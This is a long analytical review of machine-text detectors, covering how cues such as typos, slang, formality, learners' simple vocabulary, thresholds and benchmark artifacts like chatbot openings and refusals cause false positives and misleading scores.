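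### Why other cues can replace the errors

Gryka and colleagues also ranked the cues without the error counts. Variation in word length and in sentence length then ranked highest in English, and punctuation marks per sentence still ranked highest in Polish. They estimate that the English detector needs at least twenty such cues to make up for the missing error counts.

These cues overlap with errors partly because the same habits produce both. Haste, for example, affects spelling, punctuation and sentence length. The writer of the first noodle review types "nite" and "goin", strings clauses together with commas and leaves out the last full stop.

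The way a program measures the cues can add to the overlap. If a writer leaves out the space after a full stop, the program may count two sentences as one, which changes the figures for sentence length. The forest also kept perplexity as a cue, and misspellings tend to raise perplexity, so the forest could still use some information about errors after the error counts were removed.

Mutual information can express this. If E stands for the error counts and S for all the other cues, then the errors add

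I(E; Y | S) = I(E, S; Y) − I(S; Y)

to what the other cues already reveal about the label. This amount can be close to zero even if I(E; Y), the figure behind the ranking, is higher than for any other cue. A cue can therefore rank first and still be almost dispensable.

### Removing a cue and changing the text

Gryka and colleagues conclude that their method can be "equally effective for English" when people use spelling and grammar checkers, but their experiment does not test this. They removed the error counts from the detector's input and retrained it on emails that still contained all their mistakes. When somebody uses a spelling checker, the same detector receives a corrected email.

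The invented typo cue shows how much the two results can differ. Suppose a second style cue, uneven sentence length, occurs in 85% of the human texts and 15% of the machine texts, and is independent of the typos within each class. It adds 1.73 to the score when present and subtracts 1.73 when absent. The typo cue, whose weights are 2.89 and −2.25, always outweighs it, so a classifier with both cues is still right 92.5% of the time. If its developers remove the typo cue and retrain, the new classifier is right 85% of the time, which makes the typos seem fairly unimportant.

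Suppose all the human writers use a checker that removes every typo and slang word. The original classifier gives a human text with uneven sentences a score of −2.25 + 1.73 = −0.52, and one with even sentences −3.98. It labels both as machine text, so its false-positive rate rises from 10% to 100%. The retrained classifier's rate stays at 15%.

The email detector would probably not fail so completely. A random forest usually picks each question from a small random selection of the cues, so many of the trees will rely on sentence length or punctuation. The version with the ten best cues, four of which are error counts, is probably more fragile. Testing this would require running a spelling checker over the human emails and then running the original forest on the corrected text.

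The first row of the HC3 table comes from a test of this kind, since the detector stayed the same while the texts changed, but it covers only the listed phrases. In a much larger test, *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) applied 13 existing detectors to 135,389 academic manuscripts before and after professional editors had corrected them. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. If detectors simply treated mistakes as a sign of a human writer, editing should make all of them more likely to label a manuscript as machine text.

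Editing made some detectors more likely to mistake human writing for machine text. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, it raised the false-positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, a later version of DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. But it lowered the rate for MAGE, a trained detector, from 16.7% to 7.6%, so correcting a text does not always make it look more machine-written. The editors also changed word choice and sentence structure, so these figures do not isolate the effect of spelling.

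Light polishing by a language model can have a much larger effect, though some of the wording is then really the model's. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), GLTR's false-positive rate was 6.8% on untouched human texts and 40.9% after minimal changes by GPT-4o, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports rates of 38% to 80% for two commercial detectors on abstracts that a language model had refined. (Tests that insert misspellings into machine text come later, with the other tests on altered texts.)

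### Errors and informality in newer work

People use mistakes as a cue too. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024), three computer science students labelled 200 texts "human", "machine" or "undecided" and explained their choices. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 wrote half of the texts, and people wrote the other half, some of which came from HC3. The students' reasons for choosing "human" included spelling and grammatical errors, such as "Eienstien" and "yhat's".

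The students finally labelled 85 texts as human and 21 as machine, all correctly. Of the 94 texts they left undecided, 79 were machine-written. A misspelling could convince them that a person had written a text, but a text without mistakes could have come from a person or a machine. The accuracy of their labels was partly due to a joint discussion. Before it, their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

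Informality seems to work similarly, though the evidence here comes from only one writer. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with access to a chatbot. One of them never messaged it and wrote two texts with frequent contractions and uneven sentence lengths. Judges who compared pairs of texts picked these two as human-written 72% and 76% of the time, but they may have been responding to the personal phrasing instead.

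Errors are still a sign of human writing when the machine text comes from newer generators, including GPT-4o, but a less prominent one. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 experts tried to identify human texts in nine languages, mostly by choosing between a human and a machine version, and were right 87.6% of the time on average. The signs of human writing included typos and grammatical errors, but also exact dates, names and places, which are content.

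The experts then wrote new prompts, asking the models for specific details, less formulaic structure, and more variety in length and sentiment. The experts' accuracy fell to 72.5%, and 19 of 26 automatic detectors also became less accurate. The experts had not asked for misspellings, so they and most of the detectors must have been relying considerably on other differences.

Language models can also serve as detectors and give reasons for their labels. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5. In one case, GPT-4o labelled conversational, sympathetic answers as human and more regular answers to the same prompt as machine text, although language models had written all of them. Mixtral, an older open model, often gave the same reason for opposite labels. It mentioned coherence in 83.3% of its explanations when it recognised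 machine text and in 85.6% when it mistook machine text for human.

The 2026 models were much better detectors than those from 2024 and 2025, with an average false-positive rate of 3.6% on the same human texts, compared with 36.5%. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is related to slang and spelling, because a model's explanation may be a justification after the fact.

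## Formal and second-language writing mistaken for machine text

A detector that counts typos and slang as signs of a human writer tends to mistake human writing without them for machine text. Some people write this way because their job or course requires formal writing. Others learned English as a second language and keep to the words they are sure of. Detectors mislabel the two groups' writing for partly different reasons.

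### Essays for an English test

The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, in which Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven public detectors, including GPTZero and ZeroGPT, on 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. On average, the detectors labelled 61.22% of the essays as machine text (390 of 637 verdicts). All seven detectors were wrong about 18 of the essays, and at least one was wrong about 89.

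On 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the average false-positive rate was 5.19%. (The paper's discussion calls the comparison group college essays, but this result is for eighth-graders.)

Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, but that figure is the share flagged by at least one of the seven detectors.

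### Why mistakes did not protect the learners

Liang and colleagues attribute the result to low perplexity, even though learners of English presumably make plenty of mistakes, which should make a text look human, going by the previous section. A learner with a small vocabulary mostly uses common words in simple sentences, which are easy for a language model to predict. The 18 essays that all seven detectors got wrong had significantly lower perplexity than the others. James Zou, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI, in *AI detectors biased against non-native English writers*, that perplexity "correlates with the sophistication of the writing".

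To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and to simplify the word choices in the eighth-graders' essays to sound like a non-native speaker's.

| Essays | False-positive rate before | Rate after ChatGPT changed the wording |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.22% | 11.77% |
| US eighth grade | 5.19% | 56.65% |

The TOEFL row is more convincing because the perplexity rose even though ChatGPT probably corrected some mistakes, which should have lowered it. The richer vocabulary must therefore have outweighed any corrections. In the eighth-grade row, simpler words and corrected spelling would both lower the perplexity, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

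Learners' mistakes seem to give them some protection from false accusations. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tested the effect of correcting the grammar of learners' essays while changing little else. This raised the detector's score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the increase for fluent native writers. Edits to clean newspaper text barely moved the score. Using a grammar checker may therefore raise a learner's risk of being falsely accused, while choosing more unusual words may lower it.

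Liang and colleagues also tested for the perplexity difference in professional writing. They used abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at a 2023 machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity. This evidence is weaker, since the p-value was 0.035 in a one-sided test. Location is also a poor guide to first language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, make the same objection to a study of scientific letters that used US affiliation as a sign of a native speaker.

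### Replications, and audits that found little bias

Several later studies agree with the TOEFL result. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review focused on medical students, reports that across six experiments detectors mislabelled a median of 55.7% of texts by non-native students and 3.2% of those by native speakers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites Stowe and colleagues' 2026 test of sixteen systems, in which learners' essays were also labelled as machine text more often.

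Other results are much less clear. The company Turnitin, whose detector was not among the original seven, reported that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That is a company's test of its own product, but it is plausible that short texts are harder. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) considered both findings and concluded that there was not yet enough evidence of a general bias. In the study of scientific letters that Du and Koga discuss, the originals were classified as human 97% to 100% of the time. (What happens when a language model polishes such texts comes later.)

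*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared many groups of writers. All three researchers work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. They ran four open detectors at their default thresholds on school essays, blogs, tweets and other texts. Desklib, E5-small and RADAR are trained detectors, while ZipPy measures how well a text compresses as a substitute for perplexity. The table gives false-positive rates, calculated from the share of human texts that each detector correctly identified as human.

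| Detector | Essays by English learners | Essays by other students | Sentences in "Gen Z" slang | Standard English sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% | 88% | 59% |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% | 96% | 70% |
| E5-small | 80% | 76% | 96% | 45% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% | 1% | 3% |

Every detector did a little worse on learners' essays, but the gaps were much smaller than the 56 points in the TOEFL study. The main problem with E5-small and ZipPy was that they flagged most of the essays regardless of who wrote them.

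Surprisingly, three of the four detectors flagged slang more often than standard English, so informality does not always make a text look human. However, single sentences give a detector very little evidence, and these three may have had no similar slang in their training data.

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, tested nine detectors on 5,138 essays from an Asian corpus, about part-time jobs and smoking in restaurants, and on essays by twelve language models told to imitate the same writers. To separate the effects of the writers' characteristics, they ran a regression with proficiency, language environment, gender and field of study as factors. Proficiency and language environment affected accuracy in nearly all the detectors. But accuracy was measured on the imitations as well as the human essays, so a difference between groups does not necessarily mean that one group's own writing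 was more often mistaken for machine text. Only 73 of the 2,569 writers were native speakers.

Writing conditions may explain part of these differences. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* points out that researchers look for unfairness in attributes such as native language or dialect, but groups of writers also tend to write under different conditions. The original comparison used test essays from a forum and American school essays. If test preparation teaches a fixed pattern, native speakers who learned it might be flagged too. To test this, both groups would have to write the same essay under the same conditions.

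### Formal writing by native speakers

Formal text can be predictable without being simple. Legal and academic writing has set phrases and a conventional order, which make the next word easier to guess. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* mentions the extreme case of the United States Constitution, which several detectors labelled as machine text in 2023. Language models have also seen the constitution many times in training. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites a finding that literature reviews in academic papers are especially prone to false positives.

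In Smirnov's experiments, formal writing by native speakers was harder to tell apart from machine text than learners' writing was. A detector built on ELECTRA, a pretrained network similar to BERT, labelled 70% of formal essays by native students and 33.5% of New York Times articles as machine text at its default threshold. For learners' exam essays, the AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99. These results don't refute the TOEFL study, which used different detectors and essays, but they make "biased against non-native writers" too simple a description.

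Smirnov gives a mathematical reason why predictability misleads. The best possible test for the origin of a text x compares two probabilities:

Λ(x) = p(x | machine) / p(x | human)

A detector that uses perplexity alone approximates only the top half of the ratio, which is how often language models write a given text. Suppose people write a certain plain sentence exactly as often as language models do. The ratio is then 1, so the sentence is no evidence either way. But its perplexity is low, so the detector counts it as evidence of machine text. Including the bottom half, which is how often people write the text, would correct for the fact that careful people also write predictably.

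Some detectors partly restore this correction by comparing a text's probability with the probability expected for such a text. Smirnov measured how often various scores rank a random formal human text as more machine-like than a random informal one. The rate was 0.907 for a score based on the rank of each token among the model's guesses, and 0.870 for one based on GLTR. It was 0.454 for Binoculars and 0.328 for Fast-DetectGPT, which make this comparison, so neither tended to score formal text as more machine-like.

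Park and colleagues' manuscripts by non-native writers roughly fit this pattern. On 104,752 unedited documents from before 2023, GLTR and three other detectors that use simple token statistics had false-positive rates of 99.8% or more, while Binoculars had 0.0%. But the test included no machine text, so a detector that never outputs "machine" would also get 0.0%. The test also included no native writers, so it cannot measure bias against non-native ones.

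### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Some of these high rates reflect the threshold more than the detector's ability to tell texts apart. Li and Wan reproduce figures from the RAID benchmark in which GLTR's false-positive rate falls from 99.3% at a threshold of 0.5 to 21.0% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Park and colleagues converted all detectors' scores to a common scale and applied one fixed threshold, so GLTR's rate of nearly 100% may be mostly a result of that choice.

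Smirnov's 70% depends just as much on the threshold. It falls to 40% at a threshold meant to allow a 1% false positive rate, and to 5.5% at one where the ELECTRA detector catches 90% of machine text from a familiar source. But a RoBERTa detector set to catch the same 90% still flagged 43.6% of the formal essays. To catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar generators, the ELECTRA detector needed a much lower threshold, at which it flagged 69% of the essays.

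A high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists. One detector in Smirnov's study ranked machine text above New York Times articles with an AUROC of 0.955, but it detected no machine text at a false-positive rate of 1%. To see how this can happen, suppose that 4.5% of the human articles score higher than every machine text and the rest score lower than every machine text. The AUROC is then 0.955. A threshold that flags only 1% of the human articles has to be higher than every machine text's score, so the detector finds none of the machine texts. It would find all of them if the threshold were lowered until it flagged 4.5% of the human articles.

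AUROC does put a limit on the two kinds of error together. Let a be the false-positive rate at some threshold and b the share of machine texts that the detector misses there. Whenever we pair a mislabelled human text with a missed machine text, the human text has the higher score, so the pair is ranked the wrong way round. Such pairs make up a × b of all pairs, which gives

a × b ≤ 1 − AUROC

for every threshold. In Smirnov's case, a = 0.01 and b = 1 give 0.01, well within the limit of 0.045. If the AUROC is very close to 1, however, a and b cannot both be large, and there must be a threshold where both are small.

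Even then, developers have to find that threshold, and one that works for forum posts may fail for abstracts. In an audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025), which *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* summarises, open detectors flagged up to 78% of the human texts in six everyday genres. With the false-positive rate capped at 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still detect machine text.

### Errors on easy texts

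Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, seem to have found the opposite problem. They split test sets by properties such as sentence length and reading difficulty, and concluded that detectors are especially likely to misclassify easy texts and do well on difficult ones. Their measure of difficulty was the Flesch Reading Ease score,

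206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

where a higher score means an easier text. The detector in this test was a logistic regression with 14 GLTR features. Its training texts were scientific abstracts from arXiv, and the test texts were essays by students and by language models.

Separate results for human and machine essays make the finding less contradictory. The detector missed more machine-written essays as the essays became easier, but it mislabelled human essays at every level of difficulty. On another test set, of scientific abstracts, it could no longer recognise human texts once their sentences were long enough, while its F1 for machine texts was nearly perfect. It was apparently labelling almost every abstract with long sentences as machine text.

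A detector that treats long, complicated sentences as a sign of machine text will miss a machine-written essay for children and flag a professor's abstract. Which of these errors appears in a study depends on the texts tested, and an overall accuracy for "easy texts" or "formal texts" doesn't show whether the misclassified texts were human or machine.

Detectors flagged the TOEFL essays even though the essays are simple. This can happen because readability and predictability are different properties. A learner's essay is usually easy to read and easy to predict. A contract is hard to read but also fairly predictable, and the sloppy noodle review is easy to read but hard to predict. A detector based on perplexity will tend to flag the essay and the contract, while one that has learned to use sentence length will tend to flag only the contract.

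A detector's performance also depends on its training corpus. The same type of logistic regression scored a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.95 on abstracts like those in its training data, 0.60 on the essays and 0.53 on abstracts from another collection. A RoBERTa detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.33 on that other collection. A detector that gave every text the same label would score 0.33 on a test set with equal numbers of human and machine texts. Doughman and colleagues found that punctuation marks and white space were among the features with the most influence on RoBERTa.

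### A false-positive rate of 76.3%

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) connect formality directly to how a detector responds to rewriting. They examined a RoBERTa detector trained on the M4 corpus. Their sample was 10,000 English texts from M4, drawn equally from WikiHow, Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and PeerRead, a collection of peer reviews. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector labelled 76.3% of formal human texts as machine text.

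Creanga and Dinu also asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to rewrite machine texts to sound more human. After three rounds, the detector still recognised 95% of them. To explain this, they measured verb diversity, the number of different verbs in a text divided by its total number of verbs.

| Texts | Verb diversity | Verbs per text | Mean detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from M4 | 0.572 | 61.6 | 0.762 |
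| Machine, mostly from the model Bloomz | 0.762 | 50.2 | 0.999 |
| Machine, after rewriting by Mistral | 0.924 | 18.1 | 0.949 |

In their view, the detector responds mainly to varied vocabulary, and a language model that tries to sound human varies its vocabulary even more, which makes its text easier to detect. They call this "statistical amplification".

Other tests also left the detector mostly unaffected. Only 2% of machine texts escaped it after translation into French, German and back into English, and 6% after simplification. A search for single words to replace found nothing useful in 49 of 50 texts, so the detector was probably not relying on a few telltale words. Of 300 new texts that Mistral wrote in the manner of an explanation for a child, a neutral text or a PhD-level text, nearly all were caught. One that escaped was about the food chain and kept repeating the same verb ("gets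 eaten by"). Its verb diversity was 0.462. (A control experiment using events instead of wording comes later.)

The results show that rewriting made the texts harder to detect, not easier as claimed. The mean score fell from 0.9999 to 0.949, and 5% of the texts went undetected, where none had before. The 95% detection rate is also not very impressive, because the detector flags three-quarters of formal human texts too. It could reach such a rate by labelling most polished prose as machine text, and the rewrites were still written by a language model.

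Verb diversity is also a poor measure for texts of different lengths, because a longer text has more chances to repeat a verb. Suppose a writer picks verbs at random from a stock of K equally common ones. A text with n verbs then contains on average

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

different verbs. The original machine texts, with 50.2 verbs and a diversity of 0.762, fit a stock of about 87 verbs. If the same writer stops after 18.1 verbs, the expected diversity is 0.91, and the measured value for the rewrites is 0.924. So in this simple model, nearly the whole increase comes from the texts being shorter. Real verbs are not equally common, and "is" or "has" will recur even in a short text, so the true effect of length is probably smaller. A fair comparison would count the verbs in samples of equal length. The prompt had also asked for text "more varied in sentence structure", which might encourage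 more varied verbs.

Length cannot fully explain the difference in verb diversity. The same model fits the human texts with a stock of about 49 verbs, and shortening them to 50.2 verbs would raise their diversity only to 0.63, still well below the machine texts' 0.762. The human texts also pose a different problem for the theory that the detector took varied verbs as a sign of a machine. They have the lowest verb diversity in the table, so such a detector should have labelled them human, but their mean score was 0.762.

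The paper is also unclear about which human texts the 76.3% describes. Its introduction refers to "formal human texts", one table gives the figure for all human texts from M4, and the section on thresholds gives it for arXiv abstracts. If the figure covers all of M4, it includes Reddit posts, so formality can't fully explain it.

If the 76.3% false-positive rate covers arXiv abstracts, it is hard to reconcile with the reported AUROC of 1.000 on arXiv texts, which after rounding means at least 0.9995. By the inequality above, a × b can be at most 0.0005 at any threshold, and some threshold must keep both errors to about 2% or less. But Creanga and Dinu say they could not find a single threshold that worked well. At 0.9999, the detector flagged no human texts but caught only 1.2% of machine texts. At 0.5, it caught 98.5% of machine texts but flagged 76.3% of human texts, so a × b is 0.763 ×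 0.015, or about 0.011. That is more than twenty times the limit, so the figures cannot all describe the same texts.

One possible explanation is that the machine texts came from all five sources. The detector could then rank texts within each source almost perfectly, even if each source needed a different threshold. The scores also cluster near 1, so a threshold between 0.999 and 0.9999 might have worked much better for arXiv alone.

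The result is also limited because the machine text comes from Bloomz, an open model from 2022, whose output may differ from human text in ways that current models' output does not. Binoculars, which detected nearly all of ChatGPT's texts in RAID, had an AUROC of 0.217 here, far worse than guessing. Either these machine texts are unusual or the score was applied the wrong way round, in which case the AUROC would be 0.783.

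Formality remains a plausible cause of the false positives. In a two-dimensional plot of the detector's internal representations, formal human texts lie among the machine texts, while casual Reddit posts lie apart. A simple check would be to report the false-positive rate for each of the five sources.

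## Layout and stock phrases in detection benchmarks

Unlike typos and formality, which are properties of the writing, some cues enter a corpus when researchers download texts, prompt models for others and merge them. The web-crawling traces in HC3 are one example.

Some of the first systematic work on this predates ChatGPT. In *Unraveling the Mystery of Artifacts in Machine Generated Text*, Pu, Huang and colleagues (2022) used three corpora of text from older models: Chinese novels continued by GPT-2, news articles continued by Grover, and short stories continued by Fusion. They damaged the texts in several ways, retrained a RoBERTa classifier on each damaged version, and compared the accuracies. Shuffling the tokens within each text lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 93.1% on the novels, from 99.7% to 99.5% on the stories, and from 92.9% to 83.0% on the news articles. Shuffling destroys a text's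 plot or argument but keeps its topic words, so on the novels and stories the classifier needed little more than the set of words in a text.

For the stories, the reason is fairly clearly vocabulary size, since Fusion used 8,392 different tokens and the human writers used 43,499. In the news corpus, the token "Opinion:" was far more common in the human articles than in Grover's. It is presumably a section label from a news site, and a classifier could use it without learning anything about how Grover writes.

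### "Here is a 7 sentence abstract"

Newer benchmarks contain cruder traces. DetectRL, which was built to test detectors under realistic conditions, contains 56,000 texts from four language models, including paper abstracts, news, stories and Yelp reviews. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) looked through a sample and noticed that many texts still contained the model's remarks to the user. They then wrote search patterns for these remarks and counted the matches.

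| Model | Matches among 14,000 texts | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | 13,796 (98.5%) | Opening such as "Here is…" (13,261) |
| Google PaLM | 4,252 (30.4%) | Refusal (1,703) |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,990 (14.2%) | Opening such as "Here is…" (1,352) |
| ChatGPT | 287 (2.1%) | Task words such as "abstract" (264) |

Most of Claude's other matches are refusals. One contains an apology that the model does "not feel comfortable generating fictional negative reviews". PaLM refused 396 of 700 story prompts that included human examples, possibly because it classified something in the examples as harmful. Refusals differ from reviews in content as well as style, but detecting them is still a shortcut, because nobody would post a refusal as a review.

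The counts include some false matches, because a search for "abstract" or "review" also finds ordinary uses of these words. Such uses could explain many of ChatGPT's 287 matches, but they make no difference for Claude, which has only eight matches of this kind.

To test whether a detector uses the openings, Dingfelder and Riess trained RoBERTa on the human texts and Claude's. It labelled 99.9% of the test texts correctly. They then put the sentence "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human texts, and the detector labelled 492 of them (87.9%) as machine text. A detector trained on cleaned texts mislabelled only 16 (2.9%) in the same experiment.

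Someone who passes off a chatbot's text as their own will normally delete a stock opening, so the cue is missing in the cases that matter most. Anyone who wants to frame a human writer can also add such an opening to that writer's text in seconds.

### What the cleaning changed

Cleaning 56,000 texts takes more than a search-and-replace. Dingfelder and Riess removed refusals altogether. For the other patterns, they deleted everything from the start of the match to the end of the sentence or the next colon. This sometimes removes too little and sometimes too much. To find leftovers, they ran a detector trained on the uncleaned texts over the cleaned ones and picked out those that it still considered most likely to be machine text. To find texts that had lost too much, they compared each one's length with that of its human counterpart. A newer language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then cleaned the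 selected texts again, with instructions to change nothing else. (It may have left a few traces of its own.)

The detector trained without the easy cue did no better on outside texts, and if anything slightly worse, though one would expect it to learn more general cues. Dingfelder and Riess trained one detector on Claude's original paper abstracts and another on the cleaned ones, then tested both on other domains and other language models. The first had an AUROC of 0.878, whether or not the test texts had been cleaned. The second had 0.846 on uncleaned texts and 0.854 on cleaned ones.

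The first detector must have learned cues besides the opening, or it could not have ranked cleaned texts so well. In the test with the added sentence, the opening was enough to make a human text look machine-written, but that does not mean the detector needs an opening to recognise machine text. If gradient starvation had occurred, cleaning should have helped more. Perhaps a pretrained network like RoBERTa learns the other cues so quickly that the opening doesn't prevent it from learning them. The other cues may also be peculiar to Claude's abstracts, in which case removing the opening leaves the detector with equally narrow ones. Testing only one training domain is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

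Cleaning was still worth it, since it removed most of the false positives that the added sentence caused. But a developer who had looked only at the scores on outside texts would have concluded that the openings were harmless. (The next section deals with corpora that researchers cleaned before they trained any detector.)

### Thirty measured properties

A reader can easily spot an opening like "Here is", but subtler traces are easier to find with a detector whose inputs are named properties of the text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) defined 38 measurable properties, such as a text's number of paragraphs, its share of pronouns and the variation in its sentence length. For each of two corpora, they kept the 30 properties that worked best and trained four standard classifiers on them: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector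 machine (SVM) and XGBoost. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and XGBoost adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Both corpora come from competitions. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, PAN 2025, which consists of human-written essays, news and 19th-century novels, along with versions that language models wrote from summaries of those texts. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which comes from a workshop at COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference. It merges HC3 with two other large collections, M4GT-Bench and MAGE.

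The table gives the F1 scores for machine text on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row gives the score for labelling every text as machine text. That score is not from the paper and was calculated from the mix of human and machine texts in each test set.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained and tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
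| SVM | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |
| Always "machine" (no training) | 78.4 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 |

XGBoost loses almost 30 points when it is trained on PAN and tested on COLING. In the other direction, the random forest loses only 0.3 points and the other three classifiers gain. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety may produce more robust detectors, or that COLING may be the harder corpus.

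The last row makes the first suggestion doubtful. On PAN, three of the four classifiers trained on COLING score within two points of a baseline that ignores the text. Even on COLING, logistic regression and the SVM score slightly below that baseline. These classifiers may have learned something that transfers, or they may label nearly everything as machine text, but we can't tell which from the F1 score.

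### An F1 of 0.81 with 74% false positives

For one classifier, the random forest trained and tested on COLING, Pudasaini and colleagues also give the counts behind the score.

| | Labelled human | Labelled machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts (3,720) | 967 | 2,753 |
| Machine texts (6,280) | 139 | 6,141 |

The false-positive rate is 2,753 / 3,720, or 74%. For the machine class,

F1 = 2 × 6,141 / (2 × 6,141 + 2,753 + 139) = 0.81

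which is close to the 0.8025 in the paper. A detector that always outputs "machine" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share π of machine texts in the test set. Its F1 is therefore 2π / (1 + π), or 0.77 for these texts. All that the 30 properties added was four points of F1 and the correct labels for about a quarter of the human texts.

F1 is calculated without the 967 correctly labelled human texts. It also depends on the ratio of machine to human texts. The test set of Morloher and colleagues has three machine texts for each human one, so always answering "machine" would give an F1 of 0.86.

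Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is much lower at 0.605, because the F1 score for the human class is 0.40. The COLING competition ranked its entrants by macro F1. Pudasaini and colleagues place their classifier seventh, apparently by comparing its F1 for machine text with the other teams' macro F1. The seventh-placed team had a macro F1 of 0.791, and the organisers' own baseline, a RoBERTa network, had 0.734.

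Even comparing macro F1 scores would not be quite fair, because the scores are probably for different texts. Machine text makes up 62.8% of the 10,000 texts in the table, which is close to its share of the competition's training and development sets (about 62.5%) but not of the official test set (53.1%). The RoBERTa baseline had a macro F1 of 0.959 on the development set.

The paper's reported second place at PAN has a similar problem. The SVM's F1 of 97.34 seems to come from the validation texts, since the reported error rates match their numbers exactly. The official ranking used other texts, some deliberately disguised, and scores on the two sets can differ considerably. *StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that averaged up to 0.976 on the validation texts but 0.897 in the official ranking.

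Anyone who reports F1 for a detector should also report its false-positive rate and the F1 score a detector would get by always answering "machine". If detectors have to be compared by a single number, macro F1 is better than F1 for machine text. Where a false accusation would do serious harm, it makes more sense to set the same false-positive rate for every detector and compare how much machine text each one catches, as Dugan and colleagues did.

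### How a test set can reveal its sources

The RoBERTa baseline scored 0.959 on the development set but 0.734 on the official test set because the organisers built the two sets differently. They made the development set by randomly splitting off 30% of the merged collection, so its texts share the quirks of the training texts. The test set comes from other sources, including essays for an English test and peer reviews. Of the 35 ranked entries, 14 beat the baseline on the test set, and the best scored 0.831.

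The organisers also supplied an intermediate test set so that teams could check how well their detectors generalise. Its 13,371 human texts all come from RAID, and its 19,186 machine texts all come from a different collection, LLM-DetectAIve. A detector that had learned to recognise RAID's formatting could label this set perfectly. The baseline, trained on other texts, was right 83.1% of the time, so it had apparently not learned to do this. But a team that trained on the set, or chose between detectors by their scores on it, might easily have ended up with a detector that relied on RAID's formatting.

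PAN's construction is more careful, but it still links genre to the label. Novels make up 80% of the human training texts but only 51% of the machine ones, because the organisers sampled about four machine texts for every human essay or news article. A passage from a novel is therefore equally likely to be human or machine text, while an essay or news article is machine text 80% of the time. Any property that separates fiction from essays, such as dialogue or past-tense narration, helps predict the label.

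### Newer generators and combined classifiers

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested two of their classifiers on texts from three language models newer than both corpora. The table shows how much machine text each classifier missed.

| Generator | Number of texts | SVM trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
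| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

This test contains no human texts, so a classifier can do well by labeling most texts as machine-written. The random forest flagged 74% of the human texts in COLING, so its low figures for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek mean little. The SVM's results are more informative because it flagged only 6% of the human texts in PAN. It missed about 177 of GPT-5.2's texts and only one of Gemini's. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that both classifiers rely on patterns specific to their corpora. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5.2 writes less like the models in PAN than Gemini does. In that case, the SVM may have learned real signs of machine text that apply only to some models.

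Combining the four classifiers seemed to help a great deal. On Ghostbuster, a third corpus with essays, news and creative writing, the SVM trained on PAN had an average F1 of 64.0, while the combination of all four had 94.61. Such a high score on outside texts is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that classifiers trained on PAN had mostly learned features specific to PAN. But the comparison is only with the SVM, so the gain may come from one of the other three classifiers rather than from combining them.

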